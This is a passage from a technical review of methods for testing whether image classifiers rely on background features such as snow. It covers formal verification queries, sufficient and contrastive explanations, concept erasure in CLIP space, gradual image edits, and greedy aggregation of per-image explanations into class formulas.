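Yet the head still relies on snow. At m = 0.6 and s = 0, the sum m + 2s is 0.6 and the label is "husky". Raising s to 0.5 makes the sum 1.6 and the label "wolf". The same change switches the label for every value of m in the box except 1. The solver has proved that the muzzle is at least as strong as the snow whenever the label is "wolf". But the rule doesn't test the weights, and the head gives snow twice as much weight as the muzzle.

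The rule can also fail for a head that ignores snow. Suppose the head outputs "wolf" whenever m is at least 0.3. The rule then fails over the full square, because at the point (0.3, 1) the head outputs "wolf" even though snow is stronger than the muzzle. A picture of a small wolf in a large snowfield could have an embedding like this, and "wolf" would be the right answer. So we can't tell whether a classifier depends on the background just by checking whether an ordering rule of this kind holds.

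Such rules seem more accurately described as statements about what accompanies a prediction in the embedding, though Mangal and colleagues call them formal explanations of why the model predicts a class. The rules are still useful, since a "truck" prediction without any sign of wheels is worth checking.

### Comparing two copies of the input

To test dependence directly, a query needs two copies of the input that are equal except in the background coordinate and get different labels. For the small box, the query is

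∃m ∃s ∃s′ ( m + 2s ≥ 1 ∧ m + 2s′ < 1 )

where s and s′ both range from 0 to 0.5. The solver returns a witness such as m = 0.6, s = 0.5 and s′ = 0. For a head that outputs "wolf" whenever m is at least 0.8, the constraints would be m ≥ 0.8 and m < 0.8, which contradict each other. This would prove that the head does not use snow anywhere in the box.

Con_spec cannot express this query because it evaluates each rule on one input at a time. Verifying fairness also requires comparing two inputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) defines a network as fair if any two inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature, such as sex or race, get the same output. If snow is the only sensitive feature, a network is fair exactly when it is unbiased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense.

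The result also depends on the choice of box. Suppose someone draws the box around training wolves that all stood in deep snow, so that s runs only from 0.9 to 1 and m from 0.6 to 1. The sum m + 2s is then at least 2.4, so every point gets the label "wolf" and the solver proves that no pair exists. The proof is correct, but it covers only changes from deep snow to slightly less deep snow. A useful box has to include embeddings both with and without snow, which a box around one predicted class may not do.

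Real embeddings have no coordinate reserved for snow, so one can choose a direction v that represents snow in the classifier's embedding space and require the second copy to be w + t·v for some number t. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* learns maps from this space to CLIP's and back, which can be used to translate CLIP's snow vector into such a direction. The constraints remain linear, and the solver handles one problem for each label the second copy could get.

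With a linear head, though, a large box almost always contains such a pair. Each step along v changes the difference between the "wolf" and "husky" scores by a fixed amount that is rarely zero, so points close enough to the boundary between the labels will switch. A more informative query is how far snow can move the score difference within the box. In the small example, snow can change the sum m + 2s by 1, while the muzzle can change it by only 0.4.

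A more serious limitation is that the query covers only the head, and the encoder may already have mixed snow into the muzzle coordinate. Suppose the encoder adds 0.3 to m whenever the picture contains snow, and the head outputs "wolf" if m is at least 0.8. The solver proves that the head ignores s, but a dog with m = 0.6 on grass gets m = 0.9 in snow, and its label changes from "husky" to "wolf". To rule this out, the query has to include the encoder, or someone has to test how the embedding changes when the background of a real photograph changes.

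### Writing queries for more than one network

Verifiers, which are solvers specialised in neural networks, mostly read queries in a format called VNN-LIB. Its original version assumed one network with one input and one output, so people had to merge two copies of a network into a single larger one to compare them. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version in which a query can declare a second network as "equal to" the first. A query can also refer to the output of a hidden layer, so a single query could constrain a picture, its embedding and its label.

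Declaring the copies equal also lets a verifier reuse results about one copy for the other. In the small example, treating the copies separately would overestimate how much their sums can differ. When m ranges from 0.6 to 1 and s from 0 to 0.5, the sum m + 2s lies between 0.6 and 2. Those bounds alone would allow the two sums to differ by as much as 1.4, but because both copies have the same m, the true maximum difference is 1.

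A solver may not be able to answer a query even when the query can be written. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) describe a system that translates high-level rules, including rules about several networks, into a form that existing verifiers accept by building parts of the rule into a new network. They tested a rule about two networks in sequence with three verifiers and a one-hour limit. One verifier reported that the rule was false, and the other two ran out of time. Every verifier ran out of time on a rule that two networks with only five inputs give nearly the same output.

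### Using a second network as the predicate

Before Con_spec, Xie and colleagues had proposed neuro-symbolic verification, in which any suitable neural network can serve as a predicate. Their example is a car that must slow down at stop signs. Nobody can describe all stop signs in terms of pixels, so they train a second network g to detect them and state the rule as

g(x) = "yes" → f(x) = "decelerate"

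where f is the network that controls the car. A rule about snow would use a snow detector in the same way.

The solver needs both networks as formulas. Each neuron gets a variable and an equation that sets its value to a weighted sum of earlier values, with negative results replaced by zero. Both networks become constraints of the same kind, so Xie and colleagues could use an existing verifier, Marabou, with modest changes. They ran 2,200 tests on networks that classify handwritten digits or German traffic signs, with a limit of 30 minutes per test.

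| Rule | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If the detector for a class returns "yes", the classifier outputs that class | counterexamples, one timeout | proved for every network |
| If the image resembles the training data, the classifier's prediction has high confidence | counterexamples | counterexamples |
| Two networks give nearly the same outputs | counterexamples | counterexamples |

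Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to follow these rules, which they say explains the many counterexamples. They attribute the proofs for traffic signs to the low resolution of the images, 16 by 16 pixels. It is also possible that some of the detectors, which had only 15 hidden neurons each, never returned "yes", in which case the rule would be true whatever the classifier did. The experiments don't rule this out, but a separate query for an input on which the detector returns "yes" would show whether one exists.

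The networks were tiny; the digit classifiers for the detector rule, for instance, had 30 hidden neurons. Xie and colleagues were testing whether the method works at all, and they say they did not study how well it scales to huge networks.

A detector also makes mistakes, and a solver is very good at finding them because it looks for any input on which the detector and the classifier disagree. That input could be a patch of noise that the detector mistakes for a stop sign, in which case the fault is in the detector, not the classifier. If both networks learned from the same photographs, they may share a confounding feature, and the rule may hold because they make the same mistake. This problem is harder to notice, so Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data and preferably giving it a different design.

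CLIP has a similar weakness. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP's scores for parts of objects depend on the part being visible. It compared scores on images of a class that usually has the part, some showing it and some not, and on images of a class that never has it.

| Images | Part visible | Same class, part absent | Other class |
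|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

CLIP's average score for a part depends much more on the image's class than on whether the part is present. In 40% to 50% of comparisons, a set of images without the part scored higher than a set with it. This is a serious objection to rules such as "if the label is 'truck', wheels are stronger than ears". If CLIP's score for wheels mostly measures how much an image resembles a vehicle, the rule is close to requiring only that images labelled "truck" look like trucks.

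Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, raise two other objections to Con_spec. CLIP may confuse similar terms such as "circle" and "octagon", and the method uses only one layer, although simple visual concepts may be clearer in earlier layers. They propose attaching small linear detectors to several layers of the classifier itself and searching for slight changes to an image that break a rule such as "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". No experiments yet support the proposal, and such a search can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist.

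### Counterexamples that no camera would take

When a query covers all possible inputs, the solver does not favor realistic ones. Xie and colleagues placed no restrictions on the inputs when they tested a rule that digit classifiers are always confident in their predictions. The counterexamples were often random noise, and none resembled the handwritten digits in the collection.

They then added an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder usually reconstructs images well if they resemble its training data and badly if they don't, so they restricted the query to inputs with a small reconstruction error. The two counterexamples shown for this version look much more like digits.

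This remedy could make a test miss a classifier's reliance on the background. An autoencoder trained on photographs in which every wolf stands in snow and every husky on grass may reconstruct a husky in snow poorly, and the query would then exclude a picture that could reveal the fault. The autoencoder needs training images in which animals and backgrounds vary independently, and with enough labelled images of that kind, one could also test the classifier on them directly.

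Mangal and colleagues say that describing realistic inputs precisely is an unsolved problem. To check the CLIP boxes, they generated images from the average embedding of the class "car", and these had recognisable car features. This supports using the average embedding as the centre of the region, but the largest violations are at the region's edges.

Even a realistic counterexample may not be an error. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) examined images that a leading verifier had changed slightly to get a different label. In one case, the classifier relabelled a handwritten 0 as a 6, and the altered image did look like a 6. They checked one digit network's counterexamples by hand, and their counts imply that the new label was reasonable in 79 of 695 cases (11%). For a network that classifies small colour photographs, it was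 35 of 615 (6%). A query that allows a completely new background permits larger changes, such as adding a second animal, so the share of counterexamples that are not real errors might well be higher.

Checking each image when it arrives avoids having to describe realistic images in advance. Mangal and colleagues suggest this, and three of them pursued it in a later case study on RIVAL10, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs* (Hu, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025). Their system summarises the concepts in a new image's embedding and compares the result with summaries from earlier correct and incorrect predictions. *CAFD* (2026) also trains a linear map from each network to CLIP's concepts to detect faults on unlabelled images.

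*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, NASA Ames, 2025) outlines a monitor for a rover that must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. The monitor treats "on the path" as true if the CLIP similarity exceeds 0.4. Such monitors check only images that a camera has taken, but they provide no proof about future images, and they still depend on CLIP recognising the concept.

### Larger heads and deployed networks

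The calculations for RIVAL10 took seconds because the head was a single linear layer. Many networks have heads with several layers, in which neurons replace negative values with zero. The solver has to consider two cases for each of these neurons, so a head with 100 of them has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Good solvers rule out most of these early, but they are not guaranteed to finish in time.

A faster method computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value from the bounds for the previous layer. The true values always lie within these bounds, so the method can prove rules, but the bounds may be too wide to settle the question. A third option counts only the last layer as the head. This keeps the constraints linear, and Mangal and colleagues' theorem allows it, but the solver then doesn't examine any of the earlier layers, because they belong to the encoder.

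Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use. Many systems rescale pixel values before passing them to the network, and people may write the rule for the original values while the verifier checks the rescaled ones. Alberti and colleagues tried to remove this mismatch by building the rescaling into the network for a well-known set of queries about aircraft collision avoidance. One verifier then reported counterexamples to three properties that it had proved in the rescaled form, although the two forms should be equivalent.

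Rounding causes another discrepancy. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while a computer rounds after each operation, so its result can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. That order may vary with the hardware and software. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a proof about the exact network need not hold for the deployed one. They deliberately built networks that behave differently in some computing environments, and none of the verifiers they tested caught all of them. VNN-LIB 2.0 requires a query to specify its number type, but that alone doesn't determine the order of additions.

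Rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually tiny, so a rule that holds with a margin of 0.1, as in the two-number example, would probably still hold despite them. But if a network comes from an untrusted source, its maker could have designed it so that rounding has a large effect.

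## How is reliance on the background tested for a single image?

In a local check, a program takes one photograph that the classifier has already labelled and finds which features keep that label from changing. This requires deciding what the background, such as the snow behind a husky, could change into, and most of the methods differ mainly in how they make that decision.

### Freeing one feature at a time

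To find a sufficient reason, a program first fixes every feature at its value in the image. It then frees the features one by one, using a solver each time to check whether any values of the free features would change the label. If none would, the newly freed feature stays free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again. The features that are still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

The table shows this procedure for an animal in snow with a long muzzle and no collar, which the toy classifier labels "wolf".

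| Feature to free | Free at this step | Can the label change? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow | snow | no | stays free |
| muzzle | snow, muzzle | yes, with no snow and a short muzzle | fixed again |
| collar | snow, collar | yes, with no snow and a collar | fixed again |

The result is {M, no C}. The program needs only one pass, because a feature that it could not free earlier still cannot be freed when more of the other features may vary. For the same reason, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) can define a minimal explanation as one from which no single feature can be dropped.

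The answer depends on the order in which the program frees the features. If it had freed the muzzle and the collar before the snow, it would have ended with {S}. To test for reliance on the background, the program should free the background features first, so that snow appears in the answer only if every sufficient reason includes some background feature. Darwiche and Hirth's theorem then implies that the decision is biased. A single solver call can test for this bias by checking whether the label can change when all the background features are freed together. The longer procedure is useful for finding out which other features matter.

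### VeriX and its successors

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies this procedure to pixels. Each free pixel's value may change by at most ε, a percentage of the full range. The program makes one solver call per pixel, so a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 calls, and each call had a limit of 300 seconds. The program first measures how much the classifier's confidence changes when it alters each pixel alone, then frees the least sensitive pixels first.

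The table compares the average explanation size in pixels and the running time in seconds for VeriX, LIME and Anchors, a later method that looks for patches that are almost always enough for the classifier to give the same label. For VeriX, ε was 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs.

| Method | Digits: size | Digits: time | Signs: size | Signs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, sensitivity order | 180.6 | 174.8 | 357.0 | 853.9 |
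| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157.5 | 383.5 | 814.2 |
| VeriX, sensitivity order, incomplete solver | 330.8 | 106.1 | 385.2 | 858.4 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13.5 | 557.7 | 26.2 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9.0 | 452.9 | 7.9 |

An incomplete solver may return "unknown", and VeriX then keeps the pixel fixed to be safe. The resulting set still guarantees the label, but it can include pixels that don't matter. A snow pixel may therefore be in the explanation only because the solver returned "unknown", even if the classifier doesn't rely on snow.

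De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, sort pixels into three groups. A pixel is "invariant" if the solver proved that the label stays the same, "counterfactual" if it found an example with a different label, and "unknown" if it ran out of time. Their program tests pixels in batches, reuses parts of earlier proofs, and tries a quick search for a counterexample.

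Earlier methods reportedly struggled beyond networks with tens of neurons or inputs with few features. The newer method found counterfactual pixels for a digit classifier with roughly 230,000 neurons. On one digit, the standard explanation covered much of the image, while the counterfactual pixels covered a small area and corresponded to a recognisable change in the digit's shape. This is a big advance in network size, but the test images are still small greyscale digits.

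Other work tries to make the calls faster or reduce their number. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses what the solver learned in earlier calls, which is possible because all the calls concern the same network and image and differ only in which features are fixed. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, check only one alternative label. In their example, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. Their program ranks pixels by how strongly they push towards the chosen label, then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can vary by ε without producing that label. For 784 pixels, this takes about ten calls. A similar query for a husky could check only whether changes to the background can produce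 the label "wolf".

### Why pixels give only part of the answer

A sufficient reason can include background pixels that the classifier is right to respond to. Wu and colleagues found many black pixels in their explanations for digits. For a handwritten 2, some pixels on the left and in the middle had to stay dark because white strokes there could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3. Similarly, the pixels beside a husky may have to stay fixed only because changing them could make a second animal appear.

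Limiting the changes to a small ε prevents this, but it also rules out replacing snow with grass, which changes many pixels by far more than ε. The traffic sign network could ignore the surroundings of the signs when ε was 0.5%, but a change that small is practically invisible. In one example from Wu and colleagues, every pixel of a digit 0 was free at 1%, so there was nothing to explain, and fewer were free as ε grew. No value of ε corresponds to "the same animal somewhere else", because an ε large enough to allow grass also allows noise and painted wolves.

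### Causal explanations without a solver

Causal explanations avoid this by letting the user choose which alternatives count. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses a definition of explanation in which the chosen features must guarantee the label in every context, or situation, under consideration. It also examines when part of this definition is redundant. One condition is that changing some features leaves the others unchanged. Pixels meet this condition because a program can set them one at a time, but properties of a scene often don't, since removing real snow would also change the light on the animal's fur.

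Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, proved that causal explanations and sufficient reasons are the same if the contexts include every possible input. Finding them exactly is intractable in general, so their program approximates them. It ranks the pixels by their estimated influence on the label, then adds them to a blank image and removes them from the original in that order. It stops when the added pixels alone produce the label and the original without those pixels no longer does.

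The method took about 6 seconds per photograph on ResNet50, a standard network far beyond what the solvers above can handle. Pixels sufficient for the label made up about 4% of the image on average. The method needs only the classifier's outputs.

The program tests sufficiency against a blank surround, so the result may not hold for other surrounds. In one photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug" when everything else was blank. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt, although the complete photograph is labelled "ladybug". The small set is therefore not a sufficient reason. In another case, a few pixels produced "wash basin" with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user require a minimum confidence.

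Researchers who use solvers object to heuristic explanations on these grounds. Wu and colleagues give the example of a program for diagnosing skin disease. If patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses, the explanation that the diagnosis depends only on the lesion is wrong and hides a bias. To test the objection, they took explanations from Anchors for 100 digits and 100 traffic signs and replaced everything around the chosen patches with parts of other images. The label stayed the same through all 1,000 replacements for only 37 of the digits and 15 of the signs.

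This is a serious result for Anchors, but the comparison with VeriX is uneven. VeriX scored 100% because its guarantee covers every change of up to 5% or 0.5% per pixel. Anchors' explanations had to hold under a complete change of surroundings, which VeriX's guarantee does not cover at these settings.

Kelly and Chockler reply that logic-based explanations are practical only for models with special properties, such as always keeping a label as more of the image becomes visible. The ladybug example shows that image classifiers lack this property. VeriX doesn't assume it, but takes longer to run as a result.

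Kelly and Chockler allow another image to serve as the mask, so it seems a tester could put 50 chosen backgrounds behind one husky and get an exact answer, for those 50 pictures only, without a solver.

### Keeping and erasing concepts

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales et al., 2026) also states reasons, but in concepts such as "forest" or "wheels" instead of pixels. The method uses a vocabulary of concepts, each with a vector from CLIP's text encoder. A linear map converts the classifier's embedding into CLIP's space, where the program erases some concepts by setting their strength to zero and keeps the others. A second map converts the result back to the classifier's space, and the classifier's head assigns a label.

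Let b be a list that marks each concept as kept or erased, e(x) the embedding of image x, h the head, and f(x) the original label. A set R of concepts is a sufficient reason if

∀b ( b keeps every concept in R → h(erase(e(x), b)) = f(x) )

and this fails for every smaller part of R. A set K is a contrastive reason if

∃b ( b keeps every concept outside K ∧ h(erase(e(x), b)) ≠ f(x) )

and this fails for every smaller part of K.

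Checking these conditions directly is infeasible, because for a set of 10 concepts out of 300, the other 290 can be kept or erased in 2²⁹⁰ ways. The test therefore relies on the assumption that the head is monotonic, which means that if the classifier gives the original label with some concepts erased, it still gives that label when one of them is restored. The program then has to run the head only once, with everything outside R erased. If the classifier still gives the original label, it also does so when fewer concepts are erased, because each of those cases can be reached by restoring concepts one at a time.

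The toy classifier breaks this assumption. It labels an animal in snow with a long muzzle and a collar "wolf" only because of the snow. If the program keeps the muzzle and erases the snow and the collar, the label is still "wolf", so {M} passes the short test. But if the program then restores the collar, the label becomes "husky", so {M} is not a sufficient reason. A user would read that the muzzle was enough, although the decision depended on the snow.

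Canizales and colleagues measured how often this happens by taking 50 of the most widely shared sufficient reasons for each group of images, adding up to ten random concepts to each set, and checking whether the label held. The label held in 99.1% of cases for the best group and 52.5% for the worst, satellite pictures of rivers that the classifier took for annual crops. They argue that the assumption mostly holds, but in the worst group a set reported as "sufficient" did not guarantee the label.

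Testing only the erasure of the whole set is safer for contrastive reasons. For the smallest sets, it provably gives the same answer as the full definition, even without monotonicity, because if erasing only part of K changed the label, that part would itself be a smaller contrastive reason. In the toy example, erasing the snow alone gives "husky", so the test correctly finds {S}. Without monotonicity, however, a program that shrinks a large set by dropping one concept at a time may stop too early and return a set that isn't the smallest, though erasing that set does change the label.

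### Three ways to erase and three ways to search

The three erasure methods differ in what they preserve.

**Ortho**, the authors' own method, makes the smallest change to the embedding that brings the erased concepts to zero and leaves the scores of the others as they were. If z is the embedding in CLIP's space, C the matrix of concept vectors, and t the list of desired scores, the new embedding is

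r = z − C G⁺ ( Cᵀz − t ), with G = CᵀC

where G⁺ is a generalised inverse of G. This can go wrong if a concept vector contains its usual background. Suppose the embedding has one number for the muzzle and one for snow, the snow vector is (0, 1), and the muzzle vector is (1, 0.9), as in the earlier example of 200 animals. A long-muzzled animal in snow is at (1, 1), with a muzzle score of 1.9. To remove the snow and keep that score, Ortho has to move the embedding to (1.9, 0). Erasing the snow has almost doubled the muzzle, so a classifier that needed the snow might still output "wolf".

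**SPLiCE** rewrites the embedding as a sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the ones to be erased. The rewriting itself loses information. With VGG19, an older type of network, it often changed the label before anything was erased, so SPLiCE was abandoned for that network.

**LEACE** uses example images with and without a concept to find the smallest adjustment after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. It is slow because it needs a new calculation for every combination of concepts.

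The search methods determine which sets to test. NaiveEnum tests every set of one or two concepts, which is 45,150 sets for a vocabulary of 300. XpEnum uses the fact that every sufficient reason shares a concept with every contrastive reason. It proposes a small set that overlaps every contrastive reason found so far and tests whether keeping only that set preserves the label. If it does, XpEnum shrinks the set to a sufficient reason. Otherwise, it shrinks the remaining concepts to a contrastive reason. XpSatEnum tests each image with the reasons found for other images in the group.

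With Ortho or SPLiCE, XpEnum took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images, or less than a second per image. XpSatEnum took about 5 hours with Ortho and 2 hours with SPLiCE. XpEnum with LEACE often exceeded the 10-hour limit.

### What the search found

The experiments covered five classifiers: CLIP with 150 concepts, two versions of ResNet18 with 300 concepts each, and two of VGG19 with 200 each. The images came from RIVAL10 and from EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images of ten kinds of land. A "behaviour" is a group of images from one class that the classifier treats alike, such as all the cars it labels correctly. Each group had at most 700 images, and groups of misclassified images usually had fewer than 100.

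The table gives the average number of reasons per image with Ortho.

| Behaviour | Kind of reason | XpEnum | XpSatEnum | NaiveEnum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars labelled correctly | sufficient | 42.5 | 547.7 | 216.2 |
| | contrastive | 8.0 | 1,601.7 | 3.5 |
| ResNet18, trucks labelled as something else | sufficient | 28.6 | 87.7 | 614.4 |
| | contrastive | 7.1 | 45.8 | 400.9 |
| VGG19, cats labelled correctly | sufficient | 62.6 | 713.6 | 167.0 |
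| | contrastive | 7.1 | 336.8 | 48.1 |
| VGG19, lakes labelled "pasture" | sufficient | 194.9 | 10,233.8 | 3.8 |
| | contrastive | 51.6 | 665.0 | 464.7 |

There are too many reasons to speak of *the* reason for a label, but a few recur constantly. In each of these four groups, under at least one erasure method, every image had at least one reason from a shared list of five or fewer. Reasons made up of one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones.

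A test of whether the reasons generalise compared the most frequent reasons in two random halves of each group. In most cases, these reasons overlapped well beyond chance. However, both halves come from the same collection, so a confounding feature would generalise as well as a legitimate one.

The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, to sort the concepts for each behaviour into relevant and irrelevant. Plausible reasons outnumbered implausible ones, but many mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. Some concepts were plainly odd, such as "fairy" or "coal" for annual crops. VGG19 did worst, which the researchers think may be due to the linear map rather than the classifier.

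This sorting is a poor test of reliance on the background because the instructions defined a concept as relevant if its presence gave useful information about the class, with "wet" for "ship" as an example. By that definition, snow is relevant to wolves if wolves usually stand in snow.

### When "forest" is enough for "deer"

For some pictures of deer, "forest" alone was a sufficient reason for the classification, as was "harbour" for some pictures of ships. Taken at face value, this means the classifier recognises these deer by the forest around them.

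Part of this reading holds even without monotonicity. If the program keeps only "forest", the label is "deer". If it keeps nothing, the label changes, since otherwise "forest" would not be part of a smallest set. Among the listed concepts, the two embeddings differ only in "forest", so the head depends on that concept at this point in the embedding space.

But Ortho leaves more than "forest" in place. CLIP's space has 512 dimensions, and 300 concept vectors span at most 300 of them, so at least 212 are untouched. Words too similar to the class names had also been removed from the vocabulary, so evidence of a deer may survive in those dimensions. A more careful conclusion is that "forest", together with everything the vocabulary doesn't name, was enough. The vector for "forest" may also encode some information about deer.

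It also does not follow that the deer would lose its label without the forest. Among the deer images that CLIP labelled correctly, "hunting" was a sufficient reason for 74%, "wildlife" for 64%, and "rack" and "forest" together for 62%. With the same erasure method, the most common contrastive reason was all four concepts together, which applied to 24% of the images. Erasing the forest alone apparently left the label in place on those images.

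The authors also tried removing the concepts from the photographs. They chose contrastive reasons such as "sea" and "freight" for a ship, and had an image-editing model replace the corresponding parts with white, dirt or grass. Erasing the concepts from the embedding had suggested that the labels would change, but 96% of the edited pictures kept their labels. The embeddings of the edited pictures still contained the removed concepts.

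They conclude that the encoder may infer concepts from context, so a ship on grass still produces some "sea". Alternatively, the "sea" vector may partly represent ships, in which case erasing it also weakens the evidence for the ship. Either way, a contrastive reason in the embedding does not predict what happens when the scenery changes. The edited photograph is a more direct test of whether a classifier would recognise this ship on land.

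### Changing one property gradually

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, also edit the image, but in small steps. They give an editing model an instruction, such as to darken a dog's fur, and raise its strength step by step. The classifier labels every version. Their score is the average size of the change in output per step:

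E[|∇F|] = (1/n) Σ |∇F(Iᵢ)|

where I₁ to Iₙ are the versions of the image and F is the classifier's output. A score of 0.01 means that the output moves by about one percentage point per step. To rule out random fluctuation, they shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and check how often the shuffled score is as high.

Changing a picture in small steps can reveal effects that comparing only the first and last pictures would miss. Penzel and Denzler imagine an age classifier and a young person whose hair turns from brown to grey to white. The predicted age may rise as the hair turns grey, then fall as it turns white if many young people in the data have platinum hair.

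Three classifiers were trained to tell cats from dogs: one on ordinary data, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. A picture of a light-furred dog was then edited.

| Training data | Score for fur colour | Label changed? | Score for background brightness | Label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
| dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
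| light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

All six scores were statistically significant, even 0.00006, which is far too small to matter. The fur scores barely differ between the ordinary classifier and the biased ones, so the change of label is the clearer sign here. The gap was larger across all the test pictures of dark cats, with average scores of 0.0015 for the ordinary classifier and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

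A second experiment tests something closer to a spurious background feature. In some collections of skin photographs, colourful patches appear next to harmless moles but not next to melanomas. Penzel and Denzler gradually blended such patches into pictures of melanomas. A ResNet18 trained on data with this bias scored 0.00531 and its prediction changed to harmless, while one trained without patches scored 0.00061.

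They also report that their score predicts whether an edit changes the label better than LIME and other methods that highlight image regions. For the two biased cat and dog classifiers, the score was right in 82% to 84% of cases, compared with 57% to 68% for the other methods. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score is computed from the classifier's outputs on the edited pictures, and those outputs already show whether the label changed.

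The method tests only properties that somebody thinks of, and the edits sometimes fail. A person can look at the edited pictures and discard the bad ones, which is impossible with an altered embedding.

### Errors from taking the background away

Each way of removing a background can produce a wrong answer of its own.

| Method | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Blurring | Removes detail but keeps colour, so blurred snow is still a white area |
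| Blanking with one colour | The colour may resemble the original background or count as evidence itself |
| Pasting in another background | Leaves seams and mismatched light, and the new scene may suggest another class |
| Editing with a generative model | May alter the animal or add objects |
| Erasing in the embedding | May leave traces of the concept, disturb other concepts, or produce an embedding that no picture has |

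Blanking the background fails as a test when the pixels are already close to the fill value, as when a snowy background is filled with white. Wu and colleagues measured the sensitivity of pixels in traffic signs by setting them to zero, but the background of a handwritten digit is usually zero already, so for digits they inverted the pixels instead.

Erasure in the embedding can be incomplete. Canizales and colleagues checked this with separate detectors trained on the classifier's own embedding. In ResNet18, the detector for "horns" gave 0.77 on the original images and 0.65 after mapping to CLIP's space and back with nothing erased. With "horns" erased in CLIP's space, it still gave 0.42.

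The label may also change only because the altered input looks unnatural. This probably explains why the ladybug was relabeled as a newt, since the classifier was never trained on a few pixels against a blank field. A tester who pastes a husky onto grass can help detect this effect by also pasting it onto a different snowy background, as a control that introduces the same kind of seams but keeps the snow. If the label changes in both pictures, the seams may be the cause. For erasure, the equivalent control is to run the embedding through the whole procedure without erasing anything, which is how the problem with SPLiCE and VGG19 was found.

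Taking new photographs avoids most of these errors. Penzel and Denzler photographed toy animals rotating on a turntable to test how CLIP responds to an object's orientation. A tester could similarly photograph the same toy husky on snow, grass and carpet, though the results might not carry over to real dogs.

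## How are answers for single images combined into a statement about a class?

Testing photographs one at a time gives a separate answer for each. Finding out whether a classifier relies on snow for wolves in general requires combining those answers, and different ways of combining them can give quite different impressions of the same classifier. In *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) combine them into one logical formula per class.

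### Revealing objects on a blurred image

The method needs photographs in which every object is already named and outlined. For a photograph that the classifier labels "bedroom", the program works as follows.

1. It records the "bedroom" score of the original photograph, then blurs everything.
2. It reveals one object, such as the bed, and measures the score again. It does this for each object in turn.
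3. If a revealed set of objects brings the score to at least 95% of the original, the program keeps that set.
4. Otherwise, it takes the three best-scoring sets and tries adding another object to each.
5. At the end, it discards every set that contains a smaller successful set.

A photograph usually yields several sets, most often with about three objects each. Because 20 objects can form about a million combinations, following only the three best sets saves a lot of time, but the search can miss some answers. Vasu and colleagues prove that the search finds every smallest set if it follows enough candidates and revealing more objects never lowers the score.

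These sets are weaker than the sufficient reasons defined earlier, which guarantee the label whatever the rest of the image contains. Here the program tests each set only with the rest of the image blurred. It also checks the score for only one class, so another class could score higher on the blurred image. Blurred snow is still white, so the surrounding snow may help a set such as {muzzle, ears} pass.

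### Joining the sets into one formula

The program next looks for a short list of sets that accounts for every image with a given label. It joins the members of each set with "and" to form a clause, and joins the clauses with "or". It chooses clauses greedily, each time picking the one that covers the most images not yet covered. A clause covers an image only if its set is one of the smallest found for that image.

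Suppose ten photographs have the label "wolf", and the search has found three different sets among them.

| Clause | Images it covers | New images, round 1 | New images, round 2 | New images, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | – | – |
| muzzle ∧ ears | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 2 | – |
| muzzle ∧ tail | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The program picks "snow" first, then the other two, which gives

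snow (60%) ∨ (muzzle ∧ ears) (50%) ∨ (muzzle ∧ tail) (50%)

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some images have two sets.

Two clauses would have been enough, since "muzzle ∧ ears" and "muzzle ∧ tail" together cover all ten images. Finding the shortest formula is NP-hard, but the greedy answer can't be much longer. If the shortest formula has m\* clauses and there are n images, Vasu and colleagues give a limit of m\* ln n clauses, which here is 2 × 2.3 = 4.6. The standard limit for greedy covers, m\*(1 + ln n), is slightly looser but seems safer, because m\* ln n is 0 for a single image, which still needs a clause.

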